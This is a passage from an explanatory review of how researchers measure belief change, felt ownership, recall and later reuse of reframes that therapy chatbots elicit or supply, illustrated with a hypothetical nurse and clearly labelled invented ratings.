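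A hypothetical example shows how these results can be consistent. Suppose belief fell by 20 points after questions, 14 after information and 8 after the irrelevant reading, and that two groups had to differ by at least 10 points for the difference to be significant. Questions would then reduce belief by 12 points more than the irrelevant reading, which is significant, while information would reduce it by only 6 points more, which is not. But questions would also reduce belief by only 6 points more than information, so the difference between those two methods could still be due to chance.

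The result doesn't show that the methods are equally good either. If the groups were about the same size, each had about 23 people. With groups that small, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either questions or information. Harrison and colleagues found no method clearly superior and called for more research.

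People in the control group, who read something irrelevant, still changed their ratings, perhaps because rating the belief had made them think about it, or because extreme answers tend to move towards the middle the second time. Some of the drop in the nurse's rating from 85 to 40 might therefore have happened without any chatbot. Researchers running a before-and-after study with no control group would attribute the whole drop to the conversation.

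The experiment didn't test whether any change lasted, because the last measurement came straight after the 15 minutes. It also used a belief that many people hold, which may be easier to give up than a thought that has kept someone awake after a night shift. But someone who is upset has more reason to work at the questions.

### From the session to the following months

A 2019 paper by Schmidt, Pfeifer and Strunk in Ohio State University's *Publications* identifies sustained cognitive change as a mediator between patients' insights in a therapy session and the improvement in their depressive symptoms. If insights help through lasting changes in thinking, a rating at the end of the session can capture the insight but comes too early to show whether the change lasts.

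Older research examines what happened in therapy just before a patient improved. Some patients in CBT get much better between one session and the next, which researchers call a sudden gain. In *Sudden gains and critical sessions in cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1999), Tang and DeRubeis found substantial changes in patients' thinking in the sessions just before these gains, but few in the control sessions. They suggested that the changes in thinking had triggered the gains. Patients with sudden gains were less depressed than the others at the end of treatment and 18 months later.

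In a later study, *Therapy Processes Associated With Sudden Gains in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, Lemmens, DeRubeis and colleagues (2021) rated 36 video recordings and separated changes within a session from changes between sessions. According to *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, an editorial from the same year, the session before a sudden gain differed from a control session most in behavioural changes. The study was small and mainly descriptive, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it raises the possibility that people sometimes change what they do before they change what they believe.

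A belief rating at follow-up can reflect what has happened since the session as well as the reframe. If the nurse asks a colleague to double-check her charts for errors for a week and the colleague finds none, her belief that she is a danger may drop because of what happened at work. If she makes another slip on the second day, it may climb back to 85 however good her reframe was. Random assignment should spread good and bad weeks evenly between the groups if they are large enough. Researchers can also ask participants what has happened since the session, though a reframe that led the nurse to ask for the double-check is partly responsible for the good week.

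Immediate measures give some information about later symptoms. In *Do Immediate Gains Predict Long-Term Symptom Change?*, Schleider, Abel and Weisz (2019) followed young people for nine months after a single-session programme for anxiety and depression. Those who had a larger immediate increase in primary control, the sense that they could change their circumstances, had a steeper decline in depressive symptoms. A larger immediate increase in secondary control, the sense that they could adjust to what they couldn't change, was associated with a steeper decline in anxiety.

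These were beliefs about control in general, and the young people who responded most on the day may have been the ones who would have recovered fastest anyway. Even if the link is causal, it concerns differences between people who took the same programme. The users of one chatbot whose belief falls most on the day could easily do best a week later, and yet the chatbot with the larger average fall could still be the worse of the two, as in the table of invented ratings.

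### A chatbot for break-ups

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, followed people for longer than most chatbot studies do. They tested *overit*, a chatbot that spends about 20 minutes on the beliefs a person has formed about the end of a relationship. Its instructions required it to identify at least one "core limiting belief", explore the evidence for and against it, and help the user consider other explanations. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to either one session with the chatbot or surveys alone. The participants' break-ups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average.

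The main outcome was distress, on a scale from 16 to 64, and both groups started at about 36. After a week, scores had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. About a third of the participants didn't answer the one-week survey. At a follow-up an average of 36 days after the session, scores were down 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. The remaining difference is encouraging, because the effects of many brief interventions fade. Menzel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaveladze and others of 12 single-session programmes for depression. Nearly all of them helped at first, but only two still showed an effect after four weeks.

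The trial also shows why retained change needs a control group. The survey group kept recovering after the first week, as people do after a break-up, so its fall at a month was 1.97 times its fall at a week, compared with 1.07 times for the chatbot group. Comparing these ratios alone would make the surveys' effect look more lasting. A better measure is the chatbot's advantage over the surveys, which shrank from about 5.5 points at a week to 2.6 at a month. A little under half of it remained, although slightly different people answered on the two occasions. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have brought recovery forward without changing how much people eventually recovered.

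Although the chatbot worked on beliefs, the researchers did not ask participants to rate how strongly they believed the old thought or a new one. The closest measure was a yes-or-no question, asked right after the session, about whether the person had experienced a sudden insight or "aha moment". In the chatbot group, 61.7% said yes, compared with 19.3% of those who had only filled in a survey.

The researchers then estimated how much of the chatbot's effect at seven days went through these insights. In their model, the chatbot raised the chance of reporting an insight by 44 percentage points. People who reported one improved by 4.03 points more than people in the same group who didn't. The product, 0.44 × 4.03, is about 1.77 points, or 32.7% of the total effect of 5.41 points in this analysis. The 1.77-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.34.

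The calculation also assumes that the insights caused the extra improvement. The researchers could assign people to a chatbot, but they couldn't control who had an insight, and people who reported one may have been more engaged, more hopeful or already improving. They may also have reported an insight because they liked the chatbot, which got much higher recommendation scores than the survey app.

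The study had no active control, meaning a comparison group that also has a conversation, so we can't tell what produced the insights. The chatbot group spent 20 minutes describing the break-up to a chatbot that responded warmly, and that alone might lead people to see it differently. They had also just seen their distress score turned into a "breakup recovery score", which the survey group never saw. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose a comparison with a supportive chatbot that doesn't challenge beliefs. If its users reported just as many insights, the restructuring would have contributed little to the insights in this study.

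That comparison would still not show who had the idea, because participants could answer yes to the same question whether the chatbot supplied the reframe or they reached it themselves. One participant wrote of the chatbot, "it gave me insights that I just couldn't see myself", which sounds as if the chatbot supplied the reframe. Another reported that the chatbot had connected their loneliness to a wall they had put up. A third described realising that they had been carrying the blame for the relationship's failure, which may have been their own conclusion.

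Researchers also can't tell from a yes whether the insight was a balanced thought. The participant with the wall concluded that they had been "self-sabotaging", which might be a useful discovery or a new way to blame themselves. Researchers could learn more by asking participants to write the insight down and rate how strongly they believe it, then rate both the insight and their original belief at each follow-up. They could then check the transcript to see whether the chatbot had written the insight first.

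## Ownership, authenticity and agency

The nurse could believe a reframe without feeling that it is hers. She might rate her belief in "One error does not make me a danger to my patients" at 80 and still think of it as something a chatbot told her. Researchers try to measure this difference with ratings of ownership, authenticity, control and agency, often treating the four as interchangeable. But a chatbot can raise one while lowering another, so it helps to separate five notions before looking at any scores.

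### Five notions and their items

Coders can check the transcript to see whether the user produced the reframe, whereas her agreement with the item "I drafted this text" is only her own account. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) used that item in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, a study of AI help with gratitude writing.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that the reframe is one's own. In theory, people come to feel this way about things they control, know well and have put something of themselves into. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured psychological ownership in professional writing with four questions about ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The most direct is "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?", which participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

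A reframe is authentic if it fits the nurse's view of herself. Yang and colleagues had participants rate "I believe this text represents my current self" from 1 to 5, and then the same statement about their "aspired self". A colleague's remark about the nurse could fit her view of herself even though she would never call it her own.

Felt control is the sense of having directed the session. One of Bui's items is "I felt in full control of my writing". The nurse might choose every topic and feel in control throughout, but still save a sentence that the chatbot wrote.

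Psychotherapy researchers use the term client agency for the broader and longer-lasting ability to direct one's own change. A client with agency decides what to work on, judges what is helping and carries on between sessions. On the Therapeutic Agency Inventory, a published questionnaire, patients rate how active they are in sessions, how much they think therapy over for themselves, and how far they leave the work to the therapist. A chatbot study would have to adapt it, perhaps with an item such as "I decided what I wanted to change". The nurse's answer would still be her own impression of the part she played, so researchers also need to look at what she did, such as whether she picked the thought to work on or turned down a suggestion.

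Scales described as measuring "ownership" can measure different things. Four of the five items on Bui's ownership scale are about contributing to the text, drafting it or approving it, and only one is about feeling like its author. A nurse who loved a supplied reframe could honestly score low on that scale and high on Zhang's, so two studies could report opposite findings about "ownership" from the same conversation.

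Bui and colleagues also used "Me–AI" sliders, adapted from a 2024 study of AI-written postcards. Participants place a marker somewhere between "Me" and "AI" to indicate who controlled the content and who took the lead, and to answer "To whom should this text belong?" The last question is partly about fairness, so the nurse might say the sentence should belong to her because it is about her life, whoever wrote it. *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of creative writing with AI, reports only a weak link between the amount of AI text in a story and the writer's sense of ownership, and recommends studying the components of ownership separately.

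### Three hard cases

Suppose the nurse answers the chatbot's questions and writes her own reframe, but disowns it the next day, saying, "I only put that because it was obviously what it wanted." Similarly, one participant in Bui's study received only questions and had to compose the letter alone, yet said it felt like "completely relying on the ai". People like this may be underrating their own work. They may also have noticed an influence that coders missed, such as a series of questions that all pointed to the same answer. A low ownership rating is a good reason to reread the transcript, but the rating alone doesn't make an elicited reframe a supplied one.

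The opposite case is a nurse who reads a supplied reframe, thinks "Yes, that's exactly it", and tapes it inside her locker. One of Yang's participants said of the model's text, "It feels like I'm the one writing it". In Pavlick's *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), people described one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. They disowned work when they had merely approved the AI's suggestions. But some felt strong ownership of things they could not have done without AI, because the vision was theirs even if the execution wasn't. The nurse isn't mistaken if she calls the sentence hers in this sense, meaning that she stands by it.

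A user whose chatbot suggested that one error doesn't make her dangerous might tell a friend three weeks later, mistakenly, that she worked this out herself. Psychologists call this mistake cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which a person remembers an idea but not that it came from someone else. In laboratory experiments, people are especially prone to it after trying to improve another person's idea. A chatbot that offers a reframe and asks the user to rework it may therefore make the user more likely to claim all of it as her own later.

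Users could also misremember supplied reframes as their own because the chatbot often builds them from the user's facts and writes them in the first person. A participant in Yang's study said that reading the first-person text felt "more like I'm hearing my own thoughts". The participant said this minutes after reading the text, when the model's part in it was still obvious, so the comment is only weak evidence of what they would remember in a month.

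Researchers can measure this directly at follow-up by showing the nurse each idea from her reframe, asking whether she or the chatbot stated it first, and comparing her answers with the transcript. They should include a few ideas that nobody mentioned, to see how often she claims ideas by guessing. In the invented conversation where the chatbot offered the reframe, it was the first to state two of the four ideas. If she claims neither of them at the end of the session but both three weeks later, her memory of the source has changed. Researchers should also count how often she credits the chatbot with something she told it.

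The table gives invented answers for these three cases and for an ordinary elicited reframe.

| Case | Who produced the conclusion | "I drafted this text" | Ownership felt, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elicited reframe | Nurse | Agrees | 6 |
| Writes it but disowns it | Nurse | Agrees | 2 |
| Adopts supplied words | Chatbot | Disagrees | 6 |
| Misremembers supplied words | Chatbot | Agrees | 6 |

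An ownership score is evidence of how a person relates to a reframe when they answer, but it can't establish who produced it. A nurse who wrongly remembers producing a reframe gives the same answers as one who did. Adding an item about who drafted the reframe helps only if the person remembers correctly.

### When a model rewrites the whole account

In the summer of 2024, Yang and colleagues had 28 people write about a stressful experience for 10 to 15 minutes, then rate their emotions and their text. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, and participants rated their emotions again, along with the new version. None reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment.

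| Measure | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 60.7% fell |
| Intensity of the emotion (up to 10) | −1.39 | 75.0% fell |
| Positive emotion (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 32.1% rose, 28.6% fell |
| Represents my current self (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 67.9% fell |
| Represents my aspired self (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 53.6% rose |
| "I identify this text as my own writing" (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 78.6% fell |

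Ownership ratings fell by 1.93 points, which is a large fall given that a rating can drop by four points at most. But participants knew that a model had rewritten their account, so anyone answering accurately should have been less willing to call it their own writing. The fall may simply reflect that knowledge, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the text failed to move them.

The authenticity ratings are harder to dismiss, because knowing who wrote a text doesn't tell you whether it represents you. They are also harder to attribute to AI, because a reframe is supposed to differ from how the person feels at the time. When the nurse gets home, "I am a danger to my patients" may represent her current self well. A balanced sentence might represent that self less well and the self she would like to be better, even if she wrote every word. Yang and colleagues compared each rewritten account with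 the participant's own distressed one. No group reframed its account unaided, so the study can't separate the effect of reframing from the effect of having a model do it.

The interviews suggest that both played a part. One participant said that positive reminders could work, but "it has to come from me". Another felt that the model was "putting words in my mouth". These complaints were about who was speaking. Others were about the content of the text, and could have been made just as easily if a human helper had written it. A participant whose visa prevented him from visiting family dismissed a line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". Someone else said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker". A writer who used a lot of metaphor missed the "jagged parts" of her story, which the model had smoothed into a happy ending.

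Participants also disagreed about the use of the first person. Some found that "I" made the new perspective easier to absorb, and one felt less judged than by a professional. Others resented it, and one asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Several would have accepted the same encouragement more readily if it had addressed them as "you". Changing the pronoun could therefore change ownership and authenticity scores even when the source stays the same. A study comparing a chatbot that writes "I made a charting error" with one that writes "You made a charting error" would partly measure the effect of the pronoun.

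Participants could edit the rewritten text only after they had rated it. Some softened sentences that sounded too certain or corrected details the model had got wrong. The ratings therefore apply to the unedited reframe, and it is unknown how much ownership the editing would have restored.

### Questions against suggestions in gratitude writing

Bui and colleagues compared two kinds of writing help from GPT-4o, open questions and suggested words, in an exercise where people wrote about what they were grateful for. They randomly assigned participants to write either a letter of thanks or a private reflection with one kind of help, and analysed data from 401 of them. In the question groups, a question such as how a friendship had affected a hobby appeared beside the text. In the suggestion groups, the model offered the next few words of the sentence, which the writer could accept by pressing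 a key. Everyone wrote for at least 15 minutes.

People who received questions attributed more of the text to themselves when they used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate whom it should belong to. The gap was about 22 points among people writing reflections, but the two kinds of help did not differ significantly among letter writers. The finding that questions preserve ownership rests on this slider alone, because the two kinds of help did not differ significantly on the five-item ownership scale or on either measure of felt control.

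Participants rated the suggestions as more usable than the questions, and those who received suggestions had a larger increase in positive feelings. The balance of positive over negative feelings, on a scale from −24 to 24, improved by between 0.83 and 1.55 points in the two suggestion groups. In the two question groups it either stayed level or got slightly worse. The suggestions therefore did better on same-day mood, although the questions did better on the slider.

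Within the suggestion groups, people who accepted a larger share of what the model offered felt less ownership and less control. The rank correlation was −0.43 with the ownership slider (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering) and −0.24 and −0.29 with the measures of felt control. So felt ownership does reflect how much came from the model, as one would hope, but only loosely. The direction of cause is unclear. Accepting suggestions may have weakened people's sense of control, or people who already felt they had little to say may have accepted more of them. Accepting more was not significantly related to changes in well-being.

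It is also hard to be sure that the questions themselves made the difference. Suggestions appeared inside the sentence after about one second without typing, while questions appeared after 20 seconds in a side panel, where they were easy to miss. Among those who gave written feedback, 16% in the question groups said the assistant was offline, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% in the suggestion groups, and 15% said they hadn't needed it or had barely used it, compared with 8%. Someone who writes a letter without any help will naturally say that it belongs to them, so part of the advantage of questions may come from people being left to write on their own. The study had no group without AI to test this.

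Gratitude writing is only an analogue of reframing, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a belief that feels true. The suggestions were also small. After one writer typed a greeting and the start of a sentence, the model proposed "thank you for always being there for me." That suggestion fills in a phrase, whereas a supplied reframe gives the nurse the conclusion of the whole exercise. The loss of ownership might therefore be greater with a reframe, or it might be smaller if she mostly wants relief.

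### Help with planning, drafting and revising

Other recent experiments have used essays, proposals and cover letters, where less is at stake for the writer but the AI's contribution is easier to vary. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) gave people AI help at different stages of a short essay. Any AI help reduced the 253 participants' sense of ownership, but help with planning reduced it only slightly and help with drafting reduced it most. As the AI contributed more text and more ideas, ownership fell and the essays improved.

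In one of their comparisons, the AI contributed significantly more ideas when it wrote a draft from the participant's own outline than when it helped with planning, even though the outline was supposed to contain the ideas. When a chatbot builds a reframe from the nurse's own facts, she may likewise see the conclusion it adds as help with wording.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. On the 7-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email. It was also 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email, so presenting the AI as a coach did not prevent the loss. Some of the gap could come from differences between the documents, because each condition used a different writing task.

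Half the participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and the AI matched its suggestions to their style. Their ownership ratings were 0.43 points higher on average, with the largest increase for cover letters, yet they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. This result is the hardest to reconcile with using ownership scores to infer who wrote a text, because the group that felt more ownership had written less. A therapy chatbot that learned to sound like the nurse might produce the same result.

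Even the ordinary loss of ownership is a poor guide to individual cases. The ratings had standard deviations of roughly 1.2 for the email and 1.6 for the proposal, so the difference between one rating of each kind, taken from two different people, has a standard deviation of about √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 points. The average gap of 1.03 points is about half that. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a researcher who guessed that the higher of the two ratings belonged to the unassisted email would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

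Effort can also raise ownership, even when it goes into something other than the final text. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), the AI wrote the stories, and people felt more ownership if they had written longer prompts. By analogy, a nurse who types three paragraphs about her night before receiving a reframe may feel more ownership of it than one who types a single line. Researchers should record how much users wrote before the reframe appeared. Otherwise, they may attribute ownership to users working out the reframe themselves when it came from describing their situation.

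Who writes first may also affect the user's sense of ownership. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write supportive messages to others with mental health problems. One user who wrote first and then had the AI strengthen the message described the work as a 50-50 effort and felt secure in owning it. Others felt they were cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write something for the AI to refine. A chatbot could likewise ask the nurse for a rough reframe before offering any wording.

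That arrangement still needs a check on the content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. If the nurse writes, "Two slips this year is too many, but they don't make me dangerous", a polished version might drop the first half. She could approve it, feel in full control and never notice that the reframe no longer answers her doubt about the earlier slip. Showing her both versions side by side would give her a better chance of noticing the change.

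Users' sense of control is most likely to differ from their actual agency when their job is to judge what the AI has written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on a model that divides writing into proposing ideas, putting them into language, producing the text and evaluating it. The nurse who reads and saves a reframe the AI wrote has only evaluated it, even if she did so carefully and rightly feels that the decision was hers.

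### Does ownership predict later use?

Researchers often care about ownership because they expect people to keep and use what they feel is theirs. Yang and colleagues write that psychological ownership of one's "health journey" determines long-term outcomes, citing a 2011 article about chronic illness. But taking ownership of living with an illness involves much more than feeling that one has written a paragraph. Their study was a single session of about an hour, so it couldn't show whether people who felt more ownership of the rewritten account went back to it.

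The writing experiments don't fill this gap. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant felt less in control, invested less of themselves, felt they knew the text less well and saw less of themselves in it. These changes were associated with lower ownership, which accounted statistically for a drop in how responsible people felt. That supports the theory about where ownership comes from. But responsibility here is also a feeling, one that Zhang's team counts as part of ownership, so the result doesn't show what people did with the text afterwards.

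Measuring immediate performance doesn't replace measuring later use either. In *Support Or Substitution*, Freise and Moritz (2026) gave some of their 136 participants access to ChatGPT for problem-solving tasks. Those participants performed better but felt less ownership. People can evidently make good use of help they don't feel they own, at least while it is available.

It is still plausible that ownership matters later. If the nurse thinks of the reframe as a chatbot's opinion, she can dismiss it on a bad night by telling herself that the chatbot has never seen her work. One of Yang's participants similarly said of the AI, "I really don't care about what it thinks, because it doesn't think." Someone with that attitude probably wouldn't return to the reframe often.

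But people also rely on words they know came from someone else. A nurse may spend 20 years repeating something her first ward sister told her, without ever thinking that she came up with it herself. The participant who dismissed the AI said that encouragement from someone whose opinion mattered could be taken to heart to some extent. Trust in the adviser may explain some of the effect that researchers attribute to ownership. Use could also lead to ownership, because a sentence the nurse has repeated through a month of night shifts may come to feel like hers. Or a reframe may fit her situation well, which would make her more likely both to feel that it is hers and to use it.

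Researchers can address the possibility that using a reframe creates the feeling of ownership by measuring ownership at the end of the session, before anyone has had a chance to use the reframe, and recording use over the following weeks. How well the reframe fits the user could still explain both. A stronger test would change ownership while keeping the source and the ideas the same. Researchers could give everyone a supplied reframe and, for a random half, word it in the user's own style, as Zhang and colleagues did with their suggestions. If those users felt more ownership and also used the reframe more, ownership could be the reason, although familiar wording might also be easier to remember. If they felt more ownership but used it no more than the others, that would be evidence against the claim that ownership leads to use.

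## Recall and reuse in later sessions and homework

A nurse can feel that a reframe is hers and still not think of it when she needs it. To measure reuse, researchers have to find out what she did when the old thought came back and she wasn't using the chatbot, perhaps on the ward or in bed. They can also test, for example, whether she can pick the reframe out of a list, but this is weaker evidence.

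### Five forms of reuse

The forms in this table run from weakest to strongest, according to how much the nurse does without help.

| Form | What the nurse does | How researchers collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Picks her reframe out of a list | Delayed test |
| Free recall | Writes down what she remembers of it | Delayed test |
| Prompted repetition | Restates it when the chatbot asks what she concluded last time | Transcripts of later sessions |
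| Unprompted use | Thinks of it herself when "I am a danger to my patients" returns | Brief phone prompts, homework records |
| Adaptation | Applies it to the family's message she forgot to pass on: "I forgot one message, but that doesn't mean I let everyone down" | Phone prompts, homework records, transcripts |

The order is approximate. A nurse who gets through a bad night by telling herself "it was one mistake" has used the reframe, even if she would do badly on a test of its wording.

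Recognition tests are easy to run, but they can mislead if the wrong options come from a different source than the right one. If the nurse wrote her own reframe and a model wrote the other three options, she may spot hers by its style, a clue she wouldn't have if the chatbot had written all four. Elicited reframes would then seem more memorable than the chatbot's, even if users had forgotten both equally. Researchers can avoid this by matching the sources, for example by using other people's reframes of similar thoughts when the user wrote her own. They also have to allow for guessing, since someone who has forgotten everything will choose correctly from four options a quarter of the time.

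A chatbot study can measure free recall with the Patient Recall Task, which Gumport, Dong and colleagues (2018) used in *Patient learning of treatment contents in cognitive therapy*. Patients had ten minutes to write down what they remembered from all their sessions so far, and coders counted the points that matched a list of what cognitive therapy covers. Callaway, Milner and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist memory for treatment contents*, gave therapists a version of the task and counted repeated ideas only once.

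A chatbot study can also check each answer against the transcript, because people sometimes remember advice they never received. A trial protocol, *Integrating the Memory Support Intervention into the Transdiagnostic Intervention for Sleep*, cites a study in which 25% of patients recalled recommendations that nobody had made. Coders should also score the conclusion separately, because the nurse could remember three of the reframe's four ideas but forget the one that answers the old thought.

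To find prompted repetition, coders compare transcripts from different sessions, looking for the old thought in a later conversation and noting whether the user or the chatbot mentions the reframe first. A chatbot that stores past sessions may open with "Last time you decided that one error doesn't make you dangerous", and the nurse's "yes" would then be weak evidence of uptake. Logs like those of Wang and colleagues, whose users averaged five conversations each, would be long enough for this comparison.

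Unprompted use is harder to observe because it happens away from the chatbot. Gumport, Williams and Harvey (2015), in *Learning cognitive behavior therapy*, gave 20 adults with depression three computer lessons in CBT and phoned them three times in the week after each lesson. They asked whether people had thought about the lesson or applied it, then checked the answers against a list of what the lesson had taught. Fewer than half of the applications were accurate. Researchers who ask chatbot users only "Did you use your reframe today?" could therefore count many occasions when people used something other than the reframe, so they should also ask what people said to themselves.

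Adaptation ranks highest because the person has to notice that a new situation resembles the old one, which people often fail to do. It may also matter most for recovery. *Sudden gains in face-to-face and internet-based cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports, from recordings of therapy, that in the sessions before a sudden gain, patients tended to have generalised what they learned beyond one situation. Learning confined to one situation was not significantly more common in those sessions than in control sessions. Adapting a saved reframe is still easier than building a new one for an unrelated thought, so the ability to build new ones needs a separate test.

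All these measures can change what they measure. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), a meta-analysis, finds that being tested on material strengthens memory for it, and that recall tests help more than recognition tests. Researchers who phone the nurse every other day to ask about her reframe are giving her practice at recalling it. That practice may most help users who would otherwise have forgotten a supplied reframe, which would hide a real difference between the groups.

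To avoid reminding participants of the reframe during follow-up calls, researchers can start by asking about the old thought ("Did it come back today? What did you do then?") and never mention the reframe. They can also choose a random part of each group to receive no calls before the final test. If those people remember much less than the others, the calls were helping the others remember.

### The reuse rate

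The number of times someone uses a reframe depends on how often they need it. A fairer measure is the reuse rate:

reuse rate = occasions on which the person used the reframe unprompted / occasions on which the old thought returned

Suppose researchers follow two nurses for a fortnight. One wrote her own reframe, and she uses it 6 of the 10 times the old thought returns, a rate of 0.6. The other was given a reframe, and she uses it 8 of the 20 times the thought returns, a rate of 0.4. Comparing only the number of uses would make the supplied reframe look better, but it was used more only because the second nurse had the old thought twice as often.

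Ordinary homework can supply the number of times a thought returns. *Cognitive Restructuring during Depressive Symptoms*, a review of how therapists teach the technique, includes recording the frequency of negative thoughts among the exercises that some programmes use. But people won't notice every return, and people who have practised noticing their thoughts may report more of them. If a chatbot made the nurse more observant, she could report more returns, which would lower her reuse rate even if she used the reframe the same number of times.

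The rate can also fall while a person is getting better. In the first week, say, the nurse's old thought returns eight times on quiet evenings and twice just after a real slip at work. She uses the reframe on six of the quiet evenings but not after either slip, so her rate is 6/10, or 0.6. By the fourth week the thought returns only twice, both times after a new slip, and the reframe still doesn't come to mind. Her rate is now 0/2, although the thought returns a fifth as often as before.

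If the thought stops returning, the reuse rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Leaving out people whose thought never returned would remove some of the best results from the analysis, so researchers should report the number of returns for everyone, alongside the reuse rate for those whose thought did return. Fewer returns aren't always a good sign, since the nurse may have been on holiday or started asking colleagues to do her charting.

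Some reuse also becomes too automatic to report. *Knowledge gain and usage of knowledge learned during internet-based CBT treatment* reports on interviews with adolescents six months after treatment for depression. Several gave examples of CBT principles they still used, but some also said what they had learned had become intuitive and wasn't always on their minds. After a few months, the nurse might dismiss the old thought before she has put the reframe into words. She would probably answer "no" to a phone prompt about whether she had used it.

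Dropout can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a study assigns 100 people to a chatbot that asks questions and 100 to one that supplies reframes, and questioning is more tiring, so only 60 people in the first group answer the follow-up, compared with 90 in the second. The average reuse rate is 0.6 among the 60 and 0.5 among the 90, which seems to favour questions. If everyone who dropped out had stopped using their reframe, the full-group averages would be 0.36 and 0.45, favouring supplied reframes. If they had all used it every time, the averages would be 0.76 and 0.55, favouring questions. We can't tell from the follow-up answers alone which chatbot did better.

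Researchers can narrow that range by contacting everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped opening the app. People may stop using a chatbot because it was useless or because the old thought has gone, so frequency of use can't stand in for the missing follow-up data.

Neither Sharma and colleagues' large field study nor Menzel and colleagues' break-up trial reports a reuse rate. Sharma's users only predicted whether they would remember their reframe, and Menzel's team mainly measured distress, which can fall whether or not anyone returns to an insight.

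### How much people remember of therapy

Patients often forget treatment recommendations, so researchers should expect forgetting in chatbot studies too. In research that Gumport and colleagues review, patients with bipolar disorder recalled only 19.6% to 36.9% of the recommendations from a treatment session, and people treated for insomnia forgot about a third of theirs.

Milner, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of memory support strategies on patient recall for treatment content*, showed short videos about better sleep to 59 people aged 60 or over, about half of whom had signs of cognitive impairment. Participants recalled 56% of the points right after a session and 39% a week later, a drop of almost a third. They might have forgotten more without the first recall test, which gave them practice.

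A nurse's reframe has four ideas, all about her own life, whereas a session in that study contained between six and 19 points of general advice, so she may well remember more of the reframe. The drop is still large enough to justify testing recall after a week as well as on the day.

Allison Harvey's group at Berkeley developed the Memory Support Intervention, which adds eight techniques to normal therapy sessions to help patients remember their content. Four are "constructive", meaning they get patients to produce their own ideas, for instance by thinking of a situation at work where a method might help. The other four, which include repeating a point or stressing its importance, mostly keep attention on what the therapist has already said. This distinction resembles the one between elicited and supplied reframes, although patients can produce their own ideas about a conclusion that came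 from the therapist.

*Can integrating the Memory Support Intervention into cognitive therapy improve depression outcome?* (Dong, Zieve and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial of the intervention, which randomly assigned 178 adults with depression to cognitive therapy with or without memory support. At the end of treatment, patients who had received memory support recalled more of their latest session. *Use and Effects of Therapist Memory Support Strategies in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bruijniks, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difference was 0.35 standard deviations and that it disappeared when patients had to recall the whole course. Six months later, the memory support group was less depressed by 0.27 standard deviations, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. Memory support therefore seems to help a little, but the trial compared the whole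 package with ordinary therapy, so it couldn't show whether producing ideas was the useful part.

Bruijniks and colleagues looked for the same techniques in recordings of 75 patients in everyday practice in the Netherlands. Therapists used a constructive technique less than once per session on average. More frequent use predicted lower depression at the next session, but not better recall, better therapy skills or less depression at the end of treatment. The recall measure was weak, though, because therapists rated their patients' memory from 0 to 10 instead of testing it.

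*Patient constructive learning behavior in cognitive therapy*, a study of 44 patients from an earlier trial, provides more direct evidence on producing ideas. Bruijniks and colleagues summarise it as finding that patients who more often went beyond what the therapist had told them recalled more at the end of treatment. This fits the case for elicited reframes, but people with better memories may find it easier to come up with ideas in a session.

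Milner and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of technique by giving each participant one kind in one session and the other in the next. Average recall was 46% after constructive techniques and 49% after non-constructive ones. But participants received six non-constructive techniques after each video and only three constructive ones, so the extra practice could explain the small difference.

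### From remembering to using

Better recall doesn't reliably lead to more use. At three points during and after therapy, Gumport and colleagues tested patients' recall, asked whether in the past 24 hours they had thought about or applied what they had learned, and asked how they would respond to two imagined rejections. Only four of the 36 correlations between recall and the other measures were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance. The strongest, 0.48, was between recall and application halfway through treatment. With fewer than 50 patients, the study could have missed weaker links. In Milner and colleagues' study, neither kind of memory support significantly affected how much people thought about or applied the advice.

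Armstrong, Gumport and Harvey (2025), in *Do the Memory Support Intervention and Improving Memory for Treatment Facilitate Behavior*, interviewed 64 patients from the large trial a year after treatment. Those who had recalled more at the end of therapy were rated higher on "engagement", which included knowing how to manage negative thoughts and feeling confident that they could. More engaged patients also said they used their therapy skills more often. This links recall to use indirectly, but the ratings of engagement and use came from the same follow-up, so using the skills may have made patients more engaged.

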